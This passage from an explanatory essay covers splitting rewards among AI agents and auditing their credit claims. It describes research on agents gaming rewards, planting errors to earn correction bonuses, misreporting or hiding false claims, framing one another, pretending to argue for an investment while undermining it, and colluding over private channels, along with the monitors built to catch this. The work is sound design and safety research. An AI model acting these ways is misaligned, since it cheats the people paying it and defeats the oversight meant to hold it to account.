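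It is better not to reward volume at all. If developers need a bonus to encourage an activity early in training, they can remove it later. Zhang describes how Moonshot gave Kimi's lead agent one bonus for running sub-agents in parallel and another for getting them to finish, then reduced both to zero during training. Otherwise, the agent could have kept earning the bonuses by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful. Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for reducing the bonuses. Other developers reward tool calls only if the whole task succeeds, which reduces the incentive to make unnecessary calls.

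### Waiting to see whether the work lasts

Some faults appear only after people use the program, so the customer could hold back part of the payment for a month. Zendesk's 72-hour wait is a shorter version of this. Clarivate also takes back credit after a retraction, but journals retract so few papers that this has little effect.

That example shows a weakness of waiting, since bad work can survive because nobody examines it. Harmless work survives too. C's reformatting will probably last longer than A's fix because it does nothing that could break. An agent should therefore be rewarded only if its work survives, but survival should not determine the size of the reward.

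A scientist usually still has a career to protect when a retraction comes, but an agent may no longer exist after a month, so the customer needs to withhold payment or take a deposit from the agent's owner. In training, a month is too long to wait for problems to appear, but developers can have another agent build on the work immediately and see what breaks.

### Paying for help, review and correction

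Rewarding only the agent that writes the final fix discourages the others from helping. In science, the CRediT taxonomy lists review and supervision as separate roles, although there is no good evidence that this has made credit more accurate. With agents, the harness can at least confirm that a reviewer opened the files and ran the tests.

For failed jobs, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* recommends repeatedly halving the record to find the first message that put the team off course. A run of 1,500 messages needs only about 11 checks. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn approval. This is fairer than blaming everyone who acted after the first mistake, but the search can miss that mistake if an agent fixed it before a later one ruined the job.

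Rewarding corrections also gives agents a reason to create errors. B could plant an error in the program, find it later and collect a bonus. A customer shouldn't reward an agent for correcting an error that it or another agent with the same owner introduced. Agents with different owners could still collude, so the bonus should be smaller than the penalty for causing the error.

Reviewers should also be rewarded when they find no problems. A review that finds none earns zero counterfactual credit, so a reviewer rewarded only through that credit would have an incentive to invent problems. A fixed reward for each review removes much of this incentive, but it also rewards a reviewer who barely looks.

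### A contract for the repair

Suppose A, B and C have different owners, and the customer hires a reviewer with a fourth owner for a fixed fee of $20. The customer divides the remaining $100 between A and B in proportion to their Shapley values, so A's share is $75 and B's is $25. The customer calculates one value per owner, so B gains nothing from using a second name if the customer can link that name to B. The customer pays A $60 and B $20 immediately, and holds the last $20 for 30 days in case a fault appears.

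C gets no share of this reward. A customer who wants tidy code should order the reformatting separately at a fixed price, because a reward based on tests of whether the program works will always be zero for reformatting.

Reruns might be affordable for a $120 repair, but they would rarely make sense for a job that pays nine cents, the average agent payment that Ramji and colleagues found, because a single rerun could cost more than the job. For work that cheap, it is better to agree a fixed price with each agent for its own task than to divide a shared payment among them.

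## How should attribution records be audited?

Every rule that pays agents according to a record depends on the record being accurate. Checking every entry thoroughly is often too expensive, so a payer can check some of them and penalize false entries.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a false claim gains an agent g, and an audit catches it with probability p. If the audit catches it, the agent gives back g and pays a penalty F. On average, the claim brings in

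(1 − p)g − pF

so it stops paying when

F ≥ g(1 − p)/p

Suppose a false claim gains an agent $10, and an agent caught making one must return the $10 and pay a penalty. If audits catch one false claim in 20, the penalty must be at least $190 to make false claims unprofitable on average. If audits catch half, a $10 penalty is enough. With no penalty, false claims remain profitable on average unless audits catch all of them.

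An agent usually has no money of its own, so the penalty has to reach its operator, who can lose a deposit, a payment or future contracts. This limits the size of the penalty. If the operator has deposited only $50, audits must catch at least one in six false $10 claims to keep them from being profitable. A payer can also stop using the agent, but this achieves little if the operator can bring it back under a new name. In a training run, a penalty is a number subtracted from the reward. Nobody loses money, so a developer can make the penalty as large as they like.

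Large penalties cost honest agents money when audits wrongly reject their claims. If audits reject 1% of true $10 claims, and each rejected agent loses the $10 and pays a $190 penalty, honest agents lose an average of $2 per claim, a fifth of their pay.

### Which records should the auditor check?

The simplest method is to choose records at random. If 2% of a large set are false, 100 checks find at least one false record with probability

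1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If only 0.2% of records are false, checking 100 of them has an 18% chance of finding at least one false record. Finding none is limited evidence that false records are rare, because even if 3% of all records were false, a check of 100 would find none about one time in 20.

Detecting that cheating occurs is much easier than deterring each cheat. If auditors check 100 of 5,000 records, any particular record has only a 2% chance of being checked, so the penalty for a false $10 claim would have to be $490 to offset the expected gain.

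Auditors who use agents' own reports to decide where to look can reward agents for reporting nothing. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report which parts of a question influenced their answer. A checker tests some parts of the question by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. If it mainly tests the parts that the model calls important, the model does best by reporting that nothing mattered, because any test can by chance count against an honest report. If the model instead gets a bonus for each reported part that the checker tests, it can gain by naming parts that had no influence.

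A payer should reserve some checks that don't depend on what agents report. When Zhang and colleagues stated the payoffs explicitly, five commercial models almost always switched between honesty and silence when the audit rule changed. The same logic applies to agents that admit mistakes. If a payer has 20 checks for 100 entries and assigns five of them at random, every entry has at least a 5% chance of being checked, even if its agent admits nothing.

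### Why most accusations can be wrong

Software can screen every record cheaply, but it will make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false records and 5% of the true ones. It would flag 18 false records and 49 true ones, so only 27% of the flagged records would be false.

Such a detector needs only a small penalty to deter cheating, about $1.11 for a $10 claim, because it catches so many false claims. A payer who kept the $190 penalty and applied it to every flag would reduce honest agents' average pay to zero:

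0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $190 = $0

A flag should therefore lead to another check before anyone is penalized. An equally accurate second detector with independent errors would leave about 16 correct accusations and two wrong ones. Two detectors built on the same model probably share many of their errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

### How well can software trace a failure?

When a team of agents fails, an auditor has to work out which agent was responsible. Researchers usually look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the team succeed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three automated methods in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

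Audits are more accurate with fuller records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with records of what each agent had read as well as what it wrote. The best method that didn't rerun anything identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the job raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%. Human experts' initial agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

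Long records are harder to audit. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a filter to select the most suspicious fifth of the steps, then gave a language model those steps and their immediate context. The best combination identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0%.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), the newest comparison, tested eight methods of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, using 1,228 failed runs. The best method checks how agents use the information they receive, to distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that mistake reached the final answer. Averaged over five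 sets of runs, the method identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time. Analysing all the runs cost about $1.90, or 0.15 cents each, which is affordable even for a nine-cent job.

That average may be too optimistic for real failures. The method found the right step in 57% to 81% of runs in the three sets with planted errors, but in only 31% and 54% of runs in the two sets with natural errors. The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the faulty step was known. In one set, a field in the log revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, so Guo and colleagues removed the field before testing.

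The errors in these benchmarks are natural or planted, and no agent tries to mislead the auditor. Even without deception, an auditor that penalised the agent identified by the best method in *BLADE* would punish the wrong one about a third of the time.

### When agents try to shift the blame

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an audit for agents that may forge records or frame one another. Agents sign their messages and cite the earlier messages they acted on. The system reports a cause only if removing it and rerunning what followed makes the failure less likely. When a failure in the tests was a real accident, the system blamed nobody, whereas judges based on language models always named someone.

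Reruns alone can still implicate an innocent agent. Suppose C damages the program only when it sees a message from A, and cites that message as the reason. Removing A's message prevents the damage, so A looks responsible. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that the system had recorded. They report separately what the agent's duty was, whether the agent broke it, whether that affected the outcome, and how much harm resulted. For example, B may have broken its duty by skipping a required test without affecting the outcome, because the test would not have found the fault.

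The guarantees hold only if the system can rerun the agents exactly, all influence passes through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. A rerun provides only statistical evidence with commercial models that don't give repeatable results.

Sometimes the record can't settle a dispute. If C rejects a message from A because the signature is invalid, either A sent a bad message or C is lying. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes blaming the connection between the two. If C later makes similar accusations against B and others, C will be the one agent involved in every dispute. This pattern appears only if C keeps the same identity and works with enough different partners.

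### Asking the agents separately

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tests whether the agents that did a job can work out what went wrong. A separate model first lists everything that could be at fault, including agents, software, equipment and people. Each agent then reviews its own log and reports on its own and the other agents' behaviour, without seeing their reports. Finally, the agents vote privately on who or what was to blame.

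In the full version, the agents also read a summary of everyone's reports and can then question one another before they vote. The researchers compared votes at different points in this process with the verdict of a single model that read the whole log.

The tests used 121 cases from the 2025 benchmark and two simulated teams with planted faults, one planning children's rehabilitation and the other trading shares. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right culprit or culprits.

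| Cases and model | Single judge | Independent votes | Votes after reading all reports | Votes after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| 2025 benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| 2025 benchmark, GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 50.4% |
| Rehabilitation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
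| Rehabilitation, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| Rehabilitation, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 18.7% |
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Independent votes did better than the single judge in all nine comparisons, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Sharing reports made little difference on the 2025 benchmark, where the logs were short, but it lowered two of the models' scores by 49 percentage points on the trading cases. Questioning recovered part of that loss, but it made all three models worse on the rehabilitation cases.

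The trading cases show how sharing reports misled the agents. Their data feed contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated later than the simulated day, and most reports mentioned it. When agents voted alone, they usually named the real culprit or nobody. After reading the reports, many kept the culprit on their ballot but added the analyst who had used the odd data. That analyst received at least as many votes as the culprit. With two of the models, sharing reports turned about half of the trading verdicts from right to wrong and corrected none.

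The comparison with the single judge probably makes voting look better than it is, because the voting protocol used the number of culprits in each case, which a real auditor wouldn't know. This doesn't affect the comparison between independent and shared votes, because both used the same rule. Independent voting cost 5 to 23 times as much as the single judge, so it is better suited to disputed or valuable cases than to routine checks.

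In the *POIROT* tests, none of the agents stood to gain or lose from the verdict. If they had, a guilty agent could have voted against a rival, and an owner with several agents could have cast several votes. The planted fault most like deliberate deception was a researcher agent that pretended to argue for an investment while undermining it. The full version of *POIROT* identified that agent in only three of 51 runs, and the single judge almost never did.

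### Looking for collusion

Agents that trade credit may give matching statements, so questioning them separately could miss the trade. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in both what agents wrote and what they did. Their simulated teams divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings or managed hospital patients. Each simulation scored every possible choice, so the researchers could calculate what an agent would have earned by choosing differently.

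An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders

If two suspected colluders each missed out on 1 point and their teammates each missed out on 4, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for collusion.

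In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, the collusion score for messages rose by an average of 0.51. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but this was not a reliable gain (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). Some of the increase in suspicious messages may have been ordinary teamwork, since one version of the scale gives 2 points for "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation".

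One model, GPT-4.1-mini, gained a significant advantage in a 50-run follow-up. The researchers had picked this model because its earlier results were high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

The researchers told agents to maximise their joint reward and tested a language model as an auditor, which read private messages and reported suspicious ones to the whole team. Over 40 pairs of runs, the auditor cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, although the confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.7 to 6.1. In another test, 20% of agents believed a false claim about a teammate's availability, but none did when they had access to a reliable record of it.

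The method assumes that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. A team of 50 contains 1,225 possible pairs, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 61 pairs even if nobody colluded. Auditors could narrow the search by using ownership records and looking for repeated exchanges of praise. The agents in the study were sharing tasks rather than claiming credit, so it shows how to measure a suspected coalition's gains but not how often agents trade credit.

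### An audit of the repair

Suppose C claims to have written the fix for the faulty program, but A says C copied it. The customer could proceed as follows.

1. Select the job. Some audits should be random and others should follow up suspicious claims, so C can't avoid scrutiny by making a modest claim.

2. Ask A, B and C for separate statements about who did what, and store all three before any agent sees another's. Each agent should be able to answer that it doesn't know. If one owner controls several of the agents, their agreement should count only once.

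3. Compare the statements with the captured logs, including what each agent read. If C opened A's file just before submitting the same code, C's claim is doubtful. This comparison is only as reliable as the protection of the logs.

4. Rerun selected parts of the job if the logs leave a doubt that affects payment. The customer could remove A's file and rerun the job several times to see whether C still produces the fix.

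5. Show C's owner the evidence and let them contest it before someone who didn't make the original finding. C's owner might show that C wrote the fix before it opened A's file. If the matter remains unclear, C should not pay a penalty.

6. Correct the reward and any rating based on it. If C took A's credit, A should receive the missing payment, and the customer should check C's earlier jobs too.

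Checking earlier jobs makes audits a much better deterrent. If C makes 20 false $10 claims and each has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 64%. If catching one led the customer to find all 20, a single penalty of about $112 would remove the average profit from the whole series. When the customer audits each claim separately, the penalty has to be $190 per claim.

As with false citations, the customer can take back credit once an entry proves false, but should penalize the owner only if there is evidence that the owner was responsible.

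### Should audit results affect training?

A developer who catches an agent making a false claim during training can punish the agent, withhold the reward, or leave the reward unchanged and use the audit only as a measurement.

Punishing false claims may fail because many training methods, like Park's, can cancel out the size of the penalty. They subtract the average reward of several attempts from each attempt's reward, then divide by the standard deviation. Suppose three of four attempts are honest and earn the same reward, while the fourth makes a false claim. If the claim raises the fourth attempt's reward, that attempt scores about +1.73. If an audit catches the claim and the penalty pushes the reward below the others, the attempt scores about −1.73, whether the penalty is large or small.

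With audits that catch 5% of false claims, the average score is therefore

0.95 × 1.73 − 0.05 × 1.73 ≈ +1.56

Training would make false claims more common even if the penalty were a million. To prevent this, the developer in this example must either catch more than half of the false claims or stop dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a penalty of 190 exactly cancels a gain of 10, as in the formula for deterrence. Raising the detection rate is often easier in training than in a market, because the developer owns all the logs and can check every report against them.

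One way to withhold the reward is to give the attempt only what an honest report would have earned. This does less damage when the audit is wrong, so it is suitable when the evidence is uncertain. But false claims that the audit misses still earn extra, so training continues to favour them.

If the developer keeps the audit out of training, it remains an independent measurement. If false claims become more common, the developer can change the credit rule or stop the run. Penalties can teach agents to hide false claims instead of giving them up, and an audit that has never influenced training is more likely to reveal this concealment. However, training will keep rewarding some claims that the developer knows are false.

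A sensible compromise is to use two audits. The first compares every report with the logs and removes credit for claims that are definitely false. The second has a different judge check a random sample of reports and never affects the reward. The developer should avoid routinely using the second audit to choose between trained versions of an agent, since that would favour versions whose false claims it happens to miss.

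Audit findings can also help agents without changing their rewards. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the decisive error in a failed run, using more than 2,000 examples. Some were natural failures in which another model corrected one step at a time until the job succeeded, and others were successful runs with a planted error. Giving the small model's diagnosis to existing teams of agents as feedback improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%.
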